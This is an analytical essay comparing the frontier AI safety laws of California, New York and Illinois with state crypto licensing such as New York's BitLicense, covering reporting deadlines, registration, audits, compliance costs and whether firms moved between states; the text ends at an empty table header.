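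California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require the same information in the report, so a lab that meets the 72-hour deadline everywhere will also meet California's.

### How New York came to copy California

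New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this sequence. The amending bill repealed the entire original text before it took effect and replaced it with a new article.

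New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers by the computing power and money they spent on training, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act uses California's revenue test instead. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Morrison Foerster describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

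IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a clash between the technology industry and the bill's sponsors, who wanted stronger rules. Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. New York gave up penalties ten times as large as the final ones to bring its law closer to California's. But it kept its shorter reporting deadline and three things that California lacks: a statement that developers must file before they operate, a fee, and a dedicated office with power to write rules.

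### Is New York's filing duty a license?

The RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fee. This requirement resembles a license, and DFS, which runs the BitLicense, will administer it.

The statement requires little information. A developer gives its names, its main address and New York offices, and three people officials can contact. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially.

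Unlike the BitLicense rules, the act gives DFS no power to refuse a filing. A BitLicense applicant has to persuade DFS that it will do business honestly and carefully, and DFS investigates its main owners, sets its capital requirements and approves its new products. An AI developer can file whatever its safety record, because the act sets no test it must pass. The act also doesn't let the office revoke a filing or order a model off the market. The office can charge a developer $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for failing to file, plus any fees owed. Wiley's lawyers read the act as also letting the Attorney General seek the larger penalties for a missing statement.

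The duty is therefore a registration requirement. Illinois copied New York's clause closely, including the third contact person, but assigned it to its emergency management agency, so a state can require developers to register before operating without putting a financial regulator in charge.

DFS could still make registration more demanding. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which gives the office some discretion to ask for more information and to treat a statement with too little detail as incomplete. The office can also write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, for example on what happened after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that DFS has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may try to lead on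 AI too.

More paperwork would still not amount to approval in advance. Hochul has gone further and raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" for AI, Spangler (2026) reported in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. That would bring back something like the shutdown duty in SB 1047. The rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication, so a rule about how developers build their models would probably need new legislation.

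The office, whose full name is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, made its first full-time hire a little over three months before the law takes effect. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

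Large developers will pay for the office in proportional shares, though the act does not specify the basis for dividing the cost. Because so few companies build frontier systems, each share could be large. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000, more than a year of daily penalties for not registering.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois revived the audits that California had dropped. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and may see unredacted versions of what the developer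 published.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from those duties and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit of this kind tests whether a lab followed its own framework. If the framework permits the release of a dangerous model, the lab can release the model and still pass. But the audit is useful because a state official cannot tell from reading the published framework whether the lab's staff follow it.

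Illinois officials have less access than the auditor. They receive the redacted report, and if they ask to see more, the developer may still make the redactions the law allows for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. DFS examiners, however, can inspect a crypto firm's books themselves. Illinois therefore depends much more on the quality of private auditors, and few people outside the labs have done this kind of work.

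### When a federal standard can replace a state report

Each law lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of some or all of the state's requirements. Suppose a federal agency published guidance that developers should report serious incidents within ten days. California's Office of Emergency Services could recognize that guidance by regulation if the guidance had reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and was intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declared it would follow the guidance would then no longer need to send incident reports to California.

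If the lab later failed to follow the federal guidance, it would violate California law, and the state could penalize it even though the federal government had no power to enforce the guidance.

New York has a similar clause, but a lab that uses it must send the DFS office a copy of each federal report when it sends the original. The ten-day guidance would probably not qualify in New York, where the deadline is 72 hours. A federal standard might therefore replace reporting in one state but not in another.

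In California and New York, the substitution covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports. The Illinois clause can cover the entire act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law limited to disclosure would not meet that condition.

None of the three laws lets a developer submit another state's filing or report in place of the one it requires. Crypto regulation goes further in recognizing other states' approvals, since California can give a conditional license to some companies that already hold a BitLicense. Narayan proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's law suits this proposal best because it lets the DFS office send reports to "other governmental entities".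 The California and Illinois laws refer to sharing reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, which may mean only the state's own agencies.

### Frontier laws and laws on uses of AI

Most state AI laws regulate particular uses of AI rather than how companies train frontier models. Colorado's legislature, for example, wrote rules for AI that helps make consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. ZwillGen (2025) separates frontier bills from those on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

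The two kinds of law apply to different companies and address different harms. A bank that uses a small model to score loan applicants could fall under rules like Colorado's even if training the model took far fewer than 10^26 operations. A lab could also train a frontier model without ever assessing a borrower. Colorado's lawmakers worried about unfair treatment of individuals, which can happen thousands of times without any single incident meeting the frontier laws' definition of catastrophe.

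Critics of state regulation often cite a count of more than 1,000 state AI bills, which includes many that never become law and mixes rules on AI uses with rules on frontier development. Counts of enacted laws also mix the two. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California passed in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

A frontier developer that sells a chatbot to the public may have to follow a state's chatbot rules as well as its frontier law. The number of state AI laws can therefore be a fair sign of how much legal work a developer faces, but a high number is poor evidence that states disagree about frontier safety.

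### How far the three laws agree

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier safety laws with closely matching requirements, although the executive order of December 2025 warned of "50 discordant" state standards. California's SB 53 lists ten topics for a safety framework, seven basic facts and four risk summaries for a transparency report, and four items for an incident report. All 25 also appear in the New York and Illinois laws. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* predicted that California's and New York's laws would have "largely converged" once New York amended its law, and the final texts confirm this.

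Most of the remaining differences are added requirements. New York and Illinois add a filing, a fee and a shorter deadline, and Illinois also adds an audit and machine-readable summaries. No law forbids what another requires, so a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest version of each rule. Morrison Foerster points out that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such express limit. This difference should rarely matter for a lab that offers its models online nationwide.

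These laws are much more alike than the states' crypto rules, even though the states had no model act to follow. But only three states have passed them. The money transmission act began as a single text, and the differences grew as more legislatures voted on it. Wiley's lawyers overstate the difference when they call New York's law "another unique state standard", mainly because of its reporting deadline, but a fourth or fifth state could add an audit, a filing or a deadline of its own.

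States may also come to apply the existing laws differently, because none of the laws specifies whether computing power used on failed runs or artificial data counts toward the threshold. New York's office could settle this under its general power to write rules. The California and Illinois laws give their agencies no comparable power, so New York could adopt an interpretation that those states do not share.

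California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider federal law and international standards but is not required to consider New York or Illinois law. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and the others kept theirs, a company whose largest model fell between the two thresholds would be a frontier developer in New York and Illinois but not in California.

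## What does it cost to comply with many states' rules?

The Texas exchange has to write an anti-money-laundering program before any regulator will license it. It would need one under a single national rule too, so the patchwork adds the cost of rewriting the program for each additional state, not the cost of writing it in the first place. The patchwork can also add costs from delay, when the exchange pays staff while it waits for the slowest state, and from legal uncertainty, when it pays lawyers to find out whether a state's law covers its product.

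People who complain about state rules usually don't distinguish between four costs: the fixed cost of any rule, the extra cost of each additional state, delay, and legal uncertainty. A federal law would remove only some of them.

### What a BitLicense costs

New York's $5,000 application fee is a small part of the cost of applying. In 2015, Bitstamp, then the third-largest bitcoin exchange by trading volume, put the full cost of its application at around $100,000, including legal work and staff time. Coinsetter, a medium-sized exchange, had spent about $50,000 (*While Other Companies Leave NY, Coinbase Submits BitLicense Application*, Bitcoin Magazine). The securities lawyer Jor Law reports in *Complying with New York's BitLicense Framework* that MonetaGo spent about $50,000 and 1,200 staff hours, and that Bittrex spent $18,000 to $20,000 and about 80 hours.

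DFS rejected applications from both MonetaGo and Bittrex. Bittrex's founder felt lucky that the firm already had much of the paperwork, but DFS found its compliance inadequate. The cheapest of the four applications may have cost less because it left out work that DFS wanted to see.

All these figures come from the applicants and cover different things. Bitstamp's figure leaves out the cost of staying compliant after approval. MonetaGo's leaves out another 2,000 hours spent on a global compliance program, which the BitLicense required but the company could also have used elsewhere.

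Later writers repeated the highest figure but changed what it covered. In 2020, Carlton Fields' *New York's Relaxed BitLicense Could Still Take Lessons From Wyoming's Permissive Approach* put legal fees alone at upwards of $100,000. A year later, Adelman and Strobel's *Kill the BitLicense* gave more than $100,000 as the total cost, without naming a company. Adelman and Strobel ran a bitcoin rewards business in New York and wanted the license abolished. Both pieces probably rely on Bitstamp's estimate. If so, the best-known number about the BitLicense describes one company in 2015.

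BitLicense holders now also pay for their own supervision. Crowell & Moring's *New Law Gives NYDFS Authority to Make Virtual Currency Business Activities* (2022) describes the 2022 state law that first let DFS charge them for it, and DFS set the terms in April 2023. Perkins Coie's *NYDFS Implements Virtual Currency Assessments Rule* (2023) explains that DFS splits its examination costs evenly among licensees, so a start-up pays as much as Coinbase. If those costs came to a hypothetical $4 million a year, each of 40 licensees would owe $100,000.

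DFS divides the cost of day-to-day supervision among licensees by size, based half on the number of transactions they handle in New York and half on the value of the tokens they hold for customers. On each measure, small, medium and large licensees are assigned 5%, 15% and 30% of the supervision hours, according to *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castañeda, 2023). The custody measure counts customers everywhere, so an exchange that signs up a million Texans could move into a higher tier in New York without gaining any New York customers.

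Cabral and colleagues mainly object that a company cannot predict its bill. The superintendent decides how much of the department's overhead to include and whether to charge a licensee separately for a specific investigation. CryptoSlate notes that DFS may also bill a company twice if it holds both a BitLicense and another DFS license or charter.

### Licenses in nearly every state

The most widely quoted cost estimate for nationwide licensing comes from *Financial Technology*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. People in the industry told GAO that getting every state license generally costs a payments firm or online lender between $1 million and $30 million, including legal fees, bonds and direct regulatory costs.

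That range is too wide to budget with, and it comes from interviews. It also depends heavily on how the interviewees counted bonds, since a company pays its insurer a yearly premium, not the bonds' face value. At an assumed premium of 3%, $4 million in bonds would cost $120,000 a year.

*States' Rights* (Daly, 2013) gives a better figure because it is a named company's actual total. Meracord, a payment processor in Washington State, spent just over $10 million and five years on its first 41 licenses, or about $244,000 each. It also sold other companies the use of its licenses, so it benefited from how hard they were to get. Xoom, a rival, opened in 2001 and received its last license in September 2013. Its head of legal affairs sympathized with start-ups but said Xoom "did just fine" when it was one.

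Xoom could grow while it collected licenses. But GAO points out that many online firms want to serve the whole country from the start, so they must pay for every license before they have much income. One investor told GAO that a start-up it had funded had spent half its venture capital on state licenses.

Official fees are a small part of this cost. Cogent Law's *Money Transmitter Licensing* puts application fees for all the states at around $130,000, which is 13% of GAO's lowest total. The law firm adds that a national licensee typically needs a net worth of $1 million to $2 million, money the company doesn't spend but can't use freely.

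Examinations add to the cost each year. GAO found that as many as 30 state regulators might examine a firm separately in one year, while a firm in the coordinated program might have two or three examinations. CSBS cites that coordination, and the shared licensing website, in reply to critics who say the states duplicate each other's work. Firms told GAO that the website reduced paperwork somewhat, but that they still had to make extra filings for particular states.

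### Delay and legal uncertainty

BitPay, a payments company in Atlanta, had been waiting almost three years for a BitLicense when Fortune (2018) spoke to its head of compliance. The Japanese exchange bitFlyer had waited more than a year for one. For a start-up that spends $200,000 a month on staff and rent, a year of waiting idle would cost $2.4 million, or 24 times what Bitstamp spent on its application. New York let companies already operating there continue while DFS reviewed their applications, so the delay hurt newcomers most.

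A company that applies to every state at once can open nationwide when the slowest state approves it, so waiting times don't add up the way fees do. Cogent Law estimates the wait at three months in the best case and up to two years in New York and other outliers. One slow agency of the 49 can therefore cause most of the delay.

Adrienne Harris, then superintendent of DFS, acknowledged in 2022 that licensing had "taken too long" and said she aimed to triple the virtual currency team that year, according to The Block's *DFS chief Adrienne Harris explains how — and why — New York is speeding up the BitLicense pipeline* (2022). She also welcomed the new supervisory charges as a way to add staff. A new applicant might be willing to pay $100,000 more a year if the department answered six months sooner.

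Legal uncertainty is the hardest of the four costs to measure. Coinsetter's chief executive thought the BitLicense had cost his company more by unsettling investors than in fees and labor. Daly describes a California start-up, FaceCash, whose founder said he repeatedly asked state officials how to get a license and never got a clear answer. He suspended the service and sued.

Square, by contrast, operated in Florida without a license for more than two years, paid a $507,000 fine and then received one. An analyst in Daly's article put the most expensive single license at $500,000, so for a fast-growing company the fine was about the price of complying. Square still took a serious risk, because operating without a required state license is also a federal crime.

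Companies can still face legal uncertainty after they get a license. Coinbase complained to the Justice Department in 2025 that Oregon had sued it over services the company considers legal under federal law, as The Block's *Coinbase urges DOJ to establish uniform crypto oversight amid state-level conflicts* reports. Some of the confusion also comes from federal rules. Firms told GAO that they struggled to work out which of several federal agencies' rules applied to them, and a law that overrode state rules would not have solved that problem.

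### How much work carries over

Let B be the cost of complying with one state's rules, and s the share of that work a company can reuse in the next state. Each further state then costs (1 − s)B, and n states cost:

B + (n − 1)(1 − s)B

In this illustration, B is the cost of complying with the first state's rules. A crypto firm that needs licenses in 49 states and can reuse half its work pays B + 48 × 0.5B, or 25B. An AI developer that faces three closely matching laws and can reuse 90% of its work pays B + 2 × 0.1B, or 1.2B. The table sets B at $100,000, roughly what Bitstamp spent, and compares the totals with a start-up's revenue and with the $500 million threshold in the frontier laws.

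| | Total | Cost if B is $100,000 | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 states, half the work reusable | 25B | $2.5 million | 125% | 0.5% |
| 3 states, 90% reusable | 1.2B | $120,000 | 6% | 0.024% |

The cost of complying in 49 states exceeds the start-up's revenue, but it would be a very small share of revenue for a company at the frontier threshold. A frontier lab's B is surely higher than $100,000, because the lab has to write a safety framework, keep it current and assess the models it uses internally. But even if B were $5 million, complying in three states would cost $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue at the threshold.

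The formula also shows how much a federal law could save. A national rule with the same content would leave B in place and remove the rest, which is 24B out of 25B (96%) in the crypto example and 0.2B out of 1.2B (about 17%) in the AI example. Most of the cost of complying with three matching AI laws comes from having such a law at all, so a uniform rule would not remove that cost unless it were also weaker.

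Meracord's experience allows a rough check on the assumption that half the work carries over in crypto. If no license cost more than $500,000, its $10 million was at least 20 times B. For 41 licenses to cost 20B, s must be about 0.52, and a smaller B would lower it, so half is near the most Meracord could have reused. The calculation combines one company's total with one analyst's estimate, and it predates the 2018 agreement to share application reviews and the model act. Reuse has probably improved since then, though CSBS acknowledges that states still apply the act unevenly.

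The 90% reuse figure for AI is an assumption based on how closely the three frontier laws match. It is generous for Illinois, which requires an annual audit that the other two states do not. If only half the work carried over to Illinois, the total would be 1.6B. If other states and territories kept to the common text, reuse would matter more than the number of laws. Even 49 frontier laws with 90% reuse would cost 5.8B, less than a quarter of the crypto total.

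Experts disagree about how a patchwork of state AI laws will affect innovation. In Government Technology's *Will Patchwork of State AI Laws Inhibit Innovation?* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese predicts that states will borrow from one another and refine their laws, while Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls poorly designed state laws the greatest risk to AI innovation. New York's decision to copy California supports Coglianese's prediction for frontier laws, but the states' many changes to the model money transmission act are evidence against it.

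### Published estimates for AI laws

The most detailed public estimate comes from California officials and covers a package of privacy rules, including duties on automated decisions. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* lists the first-year costs as about $369 million for updates to existing privacy rules, $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits, $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for rules on automated decisions. More than half of the total of about $3.4 billion is for cybersecurity audits, which a company would need whether or not it used AI.

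The $207 million estimate for risk assessments is the average of three cases that differ in how many firms the rule would cover. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* explains that officials talked to people in the industry and settled on 120 hours of work per firm at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per firm. If the rule applied to all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law, the cost would be $354 million. The medium case is $177 million and the low case is $89 million. The essay rightly objects to averaging the three, because the result does not describe a likely outcome.

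Jordan Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projected cost of more than half a billion dollars for California's algorithm rule. Each figure covers only one state, so neither measures the cost of complying with many states' rules.

The estimate for Colorado's 2024 law on consequential decisions is larger. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank, used an economic model of the state to predict that the law would reduce employment in 2030 by roughly 40,000 jobs, state GDP by more than $4 billion and output by nearly $7 billion. The GDP and output figures overlap, because output counts goods that businesses sell to each other as well as final sales. The model assumes that staff time spent on compliance comes out of other productive work, so its results depend on how many hours compliance would take. Colorado delayed the law to June 2026, and its governor asked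 legislators to rework it.

The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. The group uses the figure to argue against a patchwork, but the study concerned Europe's single set of rules, so it estimates B in the formula. Applying the percentage to frontier models would also be a mistake. It would put compliance at $86 million for a $500 million system, but the cost of writing a safety framework doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of the computers.

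These estimates concern the tens of thousands of businesses that use AI to make decisions about people or build products for such uses. None of the estimates covers the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

### Do small developers bear the burden?

Critics say that a large company can spread the cost of a legal department over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up cannot. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that differing state laws are therefore a manageable expense for incumbents but a barrier to entry for start-ups. In a Chamber of Commerce survey reported by CIO Dive, 65% of small-business owners feared compliance and lawsuit costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024. The survey did not measure how much they actually spent.

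The arithmetic supports the critics when a rule applies to companies of every size. The BitLicense has no revenue threshold, and DFS splits its examination costs evenly, so New York's crypto rules are proportionally most expensive for the smallest licensees. Laws on uses of AI can have the same effect. Colorado's law exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, but set fines of $20,000 per violation, S&P Global reports. A company with 60 employees that used an AI hiring tool would have had to do the full assessment.

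Some small companies would also have to pay to learn that a law does not apply to them. *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that Colorado's definitions could cover a spreadsheet that uses formulas. Frontier laws pose this problem much less often, because a company knows whether its revenue exceeds $500 million and very few have trained a model using 10^26 operations.

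The argument that the frontier laws burden small developers is therefore weak. The revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the main duties, and a start-up that builds its product on another company's model has not trained a frontier model. A small company that did train one would have to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but this would cost little compared with the training. Labs could pass their compliance costs on to customers, but these costs are around 1% of revenue, so prices would rise only slightly.

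The International Center for Law & Economics wants a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but it grants that New York's RAISE Act targets "large, deep-pocketed firms". It worries that qualified auditors are scarce and that waiting for them could slow developers of all sizes. New York dropped audits from the final act, so this objection now applies to Illinois, which requires an audit once a year and not before each release. A shortage there would therefore probably raise auditors' prices more than it delayed new models.

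### When differing duties conflict

The formula treats each state's extra duties as more work of the same kind. That is accurate for a second form or a shorter deadline, but not for the varying capital and reserve rules that crypto firms face. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government note that these rules can force a company licensed in many states to hold more capital than any single state requires. The company then has less money for the rest of its business, however efficiently it handles the paperwork.

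For AI, the comparable danger is a required test. Suppose California required one test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons before each release, and New York required a different one. A lab could run both, but it would need specialist staff and computing time for each, and it couldn't release the model until the slower test was finished. If a new model raised revenue by 10% at a lab earning $500 million a year, each week of delay would cost nearly $1 million. That equals the extra cost of the second and third states combined in the example where B is $5 million.

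Two states' tests can also conflict. One state might require a model to refuse nearly all detailed questions about dangerous viruses, while another might require it to answer most of those that a vaccine researcher would ask. A model that passed one of these tests might always fail the other. The lab could adjust a separate version for one state, which is much cheaper than a new training run, but it would then have to test and maintain two models.

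Current frontier AI laws let developers choose their own tests, so a developer can use the same ones everywhere. If a state required a test that conflicted with another state's, a developer would have to decide whether serving customers in that state justified building a separate model.

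## Did firms leave strict states for lenient ones?

If the Texas exchange decides that New York's rules cost too much, it has to close its New York accounts to avoid them. It needs a BitLicense to serve even one customer in Buffalo, although its headquarters are outside New York. A Manhattan exchange that moved its office to Texas but kept its New York customers would still need the license.

A company can also get a charter from a friendlier state, as Kraken did in Wyoming. The charter changes which agency supervises part of its business, but other states don't have to honor it. People call all of these decisions "leaving", though they affect different people. A state loses jobs and tax revenue when a company relocates, while its residents lose a service if the company refuses to serve them. A charter from another state may do the first state little harm.

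### The 2015 exits from New York

Companies already doing business in New York had until August 2015 to apply for a BitLicense. Roberts (2015), in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*, named ten that left instead: Bitfinex, BitQuick, BTCGuild, Eobot, Genesis Mining, GoCoin, Kraken, LocalBitcoins, Paxful and Poloniex. An eleventh, ShapeShift, had cut off its New York customers within days of the rule's release.

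Roberts reports that some companies based in New York moved out of the state, but does not name them. Others stopped serving New Yorkers. Kraken, which was already based in San Francisco, said that serving New Yorkers was not worth the price of the license. Genesis Mining objected on principle, calling the rule "an obstacle to free market innovation".

By Kraken's reasoning, a license can be worth the cost for a large exchange but not for a small one. Suppose an exchange earns $20 a year from each customer and would have to spend $100,000 on its application, about what Bitstamp spent. It would need 5,000 New York customers to recover the cost within a year. New York has about 6% of the country's population, so an exchange with 50,000 customers spread evenly across the population would have only 3,000 there. An exchange with a million customers would have 60,000 in New York and earn $1.2 million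 a year from them.

The companies that stayed broadly fit this pattern. Roberts writes that most of the best-funded bitcoin companies stayed, including Coinbase, Circle, 21 Inc. and itBit. Bitreserve, a South Carolina company with New York clients, planned to get licenses in all 50 states. Gemini, which had not yet opened its exchange, was willing to wait for approval. Bitfinex was the most significant company to leave that week.

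Twenty-two companies had applied by mid-August, twice as many as the 11 departures Roberts names, although his list is not complete. Applying let an existing business keep operating while DFS decided, so an application did not show that a company liked the rule. Jaron Lukasiewicz, Coinsetter's chief executive, disliked the BitLicense and seriously considered not applying, but he did so because he feared the legal risk and thought a license might make customers feel safer.

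The word "exodus" also made the departures sound more certain and permanent than they were. Fortune listed Xapo among the companies leaving, then had to correct the article. Any company that left could apply later, and from 2020 it could also return by partnering with an established licensee. A list from the week of the deadline doesn't show how long companies stayed away.

Crypto advocates worried more about companies that would never form. In *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense’s threat to innovation*, Coin Center accepted that well-funded start-ups would manage to comply, but feared that founders working in garages and dorm rooms would read the requirements and never start a company. A count of departures would miss that loss, so assessing it requires looking at what happened to young companies after the rule took effect.

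### What happened to investment

The best evidence comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Its paper *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024, revised May 2025) compared state crypto laws with the money crypto companies raised from professional investors.

The researchers first built an index of state crypto law for every month from January 2010 to December 2022. Each month, a state scored one point for each of 15 kinds of law it had in force. These included special crypto licenses, rules for crypto ATMs, taxes on crypto income, permission for state banks to hold tokens, and regulatory sandboxes. The average score over the period was about one, and no state scored above seven.

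The index measures how many subjects a state's laws cover, not how strict they are. A tax exemption adds a point, just as a licensing requirement does. Wyoming's laws welcoming crypto businesses raised its score, even though critics of regulation usually cite Wyoming as the alternative to New York.

Aquilina and colleagues then matched the index to more than 3,600 funding deals, over 90% of them venture capital. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide swings in crypto investment. In states with large financial industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index (about 1.4 points) was associated with about 30% more capital raised. In other states, they found no statistically significant change.

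The 30% figure applies to about half the states, because Aquilina and colleagues counted a state as a financial hub if its finance and insurance industry was larger than the median. The figure is also a correlation. States passed more crypto rules where companies spent more on crypto lobbying, and this link was four times as strong in the hubs. Investors may have pressed for rules where they already planned to invest, which would produce the same pattern even if the rules had no effect.

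To address this problem, the researchers replaced each state's score with one predicted from other states' laws or from federal justice grants. The link between regulation and investment was still stronger in the hubs than in other states. But most of these predictions were weak by the usual statistical standard, so they are only limited evidence that regulation caused the investment.

### New York firms and their matches

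The BitLicense offered a better test because New York's rules changed sharply on a known date. Aquilina and colleagues matched crypto companies based in New York with companies in other states by age, line of business, type of deal, the chief executive's sex and education, and the state's score on the index. They followed the final sample of 152 companies for about two years before and two years after the rule took effect.

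The two groups had raised money at a similar pace before the BitLicense. Two years after it, the New York companies had raised on average 1.4 times as much as their matches. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between companies gave a smaller gain of about 26%, or $1.1 million per company. Adding controls for characteristics such as company age and number of deals made the estimated gain larger but no longer statistically significant. The average benefit to New York companies is therefore much less certain than it appears from the 1.4 figure.

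The result for young companies is stronger. Companies less than two years old gained more than older New York companies, and this difference remained significant with the added controls. The differences for brand-new companies and for software companies, which have few physical assets to offer as security, also remained significant. The largest estimate is that brand-new companies raised six to eight times as much relative to older ones as before, but New York's new companies had started from a low level. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that these companies gained about 22% overall, or $925,000.

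They argue that investors often cannot tell a sound young crypto company from a bad one, and that regulation makes the choice easier. Investors' behavior after the BitLicense fits this explanation. Foreign investors put nearly twice as much into New York companies, and investors who did not specialize in crypto put in about 40% more. Both groups would have found it hard to judge these companies on their own. Among young companies, a larger share of the money also went to those still in business in October 2023.

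Two placebo tests checked for other explanations. The first checked whether crypto investment had boomed across big technology states. The researchers treated California as though it had introduced the BitLicense and found no significant extra gain for its young, new or software companies. The second checked whether investors had become keener on New York in general. New York's other financial technology companies did not keep up with its crypto companies, as they should have if that were the explanation.

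The California test is more convincing than the comparison within New York, where the reported margins of error are often close to zero, which is implausible for a sample of this size. The calculation groups companies by city, and most of New York's companies are probably in the same city, which can make the margins far too small.

The timing also raises a problem for the proposed explanation. DFS had issued only three BitLicenses by September 2017, when the comparison ended, so investors could not have relied on its approval to choose among dozens of New York companies. Investors may have expected the rules to improve the whole market, or companies may have kept better records to prepare for applying. Aquilina and colleagues also mention that common standards might have drawn companies together in one place, but had no data to test this.

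The license's effect is also hard to judge from this result because the study sorted companies by headquarters, while the BitLicense applies to companies that serve New Yorkers. A San Francisco exchange with customers in New York needed the license, but the study counted it as a company outside New York. Some companies in the comparison group therefore faced the same burden as those based in New York.

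For the same reason, the study cannot show how much the exits harmed New Yorkers. If Kraken closed every New York account and raised more money the next year, it would appear in the data as a successful California company. The researchers did not measure lost services, higher fees or consumers' welfare. They found that new companies raised more money, which is evidence against Coin Center's fear, but the data exclude founders who gave up before seeking investment.

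Aquilina and colleagues looked for young companies that had moved to New York after the BitLicense took effect and found very little data. Filings with the federal securities regulator showed that only 2.5% of all reporting US companies relocated during the period. That rate covers every industry and every motive, so it can't show how crypto companies responded to the BitLicense. But it does suggest that headquarters moves are a poor measure of a state rule's effects.

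Aquilina and colleagues suggest that their results also apply to artificial intelligence. This may be true of AI start-ups that outside investors find hard to judge. It is less likely to be true of frontier developers, which are few and large. A lab with $500 million in revenue already attracts close attention from investors, though a published safety framework might reassure some of them.

### Wyoming's attempt to attract crypto firms

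Wyoming can be used to test whether lenient rules attract firms. Starting in 2018, its legislature exempted some digital assets from the state's money transmission and securities laws, and it later added the bank charter. *State Crypto Regulation* (Bender, 2022) describes these laws as a deliberate strategy to attract the industry.

Wyoming's strategy earned it a good reputation and attracted at least one well-known firm, Kraken, which had refused New York customers in 2015 because of that state's rule. Wyoming's rule gave Kraken a banking option that New York had not. Neither event by itself shows how many people Kraken employed in either state.

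Investment did not follow in the same way. Aquilina and colleagues report no sustained increase in venture funding in Wyoming, which is not a financial hub by their definition. In New York, young companies raised more money despite the state's strict license. The most likely reason is that New York already had investors, customers and specialist staff, which Wyoming could not create by changing its laws.

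The data end in 2022, three years after Wyoming created its charter, so they would not show benefits that took longer to appear. Venture funding is also not the same as jobs. A bank could hire 50 people in Cheyenne without raising any venture funding, and a start-up could raise $50 million under a Wyoming address while its engineers worked in California.

Bender cites a description of Wyoming as the "Delaware of digital asset law". Many large companies incorporate in Delaware for its business law but keep their offices and staff elsewhere. If Wyoming succeeds in the same way, it will collect fees and gain legal influence but may get few of the industry's jobs. The number of charters a state grants is therefore weak evidence that companies have moved there.

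### What a frontier developer could gain by moving

Moving to Texas would not free an AI lab from California's frontier law, because none of the three frontier laws bases a developer's duties on where it has its headquarters. New York and Illinois ask for the address of a developer's principal place of business in disclosure statements, but nothing else in their acts depends on that address.

California's law has no clause limiting it to models made or offered in the state. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes duties that depend on being a frontier developer. The safety framework section, as given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, begins with what "a large frontier developer shall" do and names no location. Read literally, it could apply to a lab that has never had a customer or employee in California.

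New York's act is narrower. The text published by the New York State Senate covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else to use, change, copy or combine with other software. The act therefore covers a lab that trains a model in Virginia and sells access in New York, as well as a lab whose Manhattan office helps develop a model that it sells only abroad.

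Illinois falls in between. In the text from the Illinois General Assembly, only the duty to file a disclosure statement and pay the fee depends on activity in the state. The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports have no such condition.

The table shows the duties a large developer would still have in each state after different moves, under the wording of the three laws. Constitutional limits on a state's power over conduct outside its borders could reduce these duties.

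| What the developer does | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
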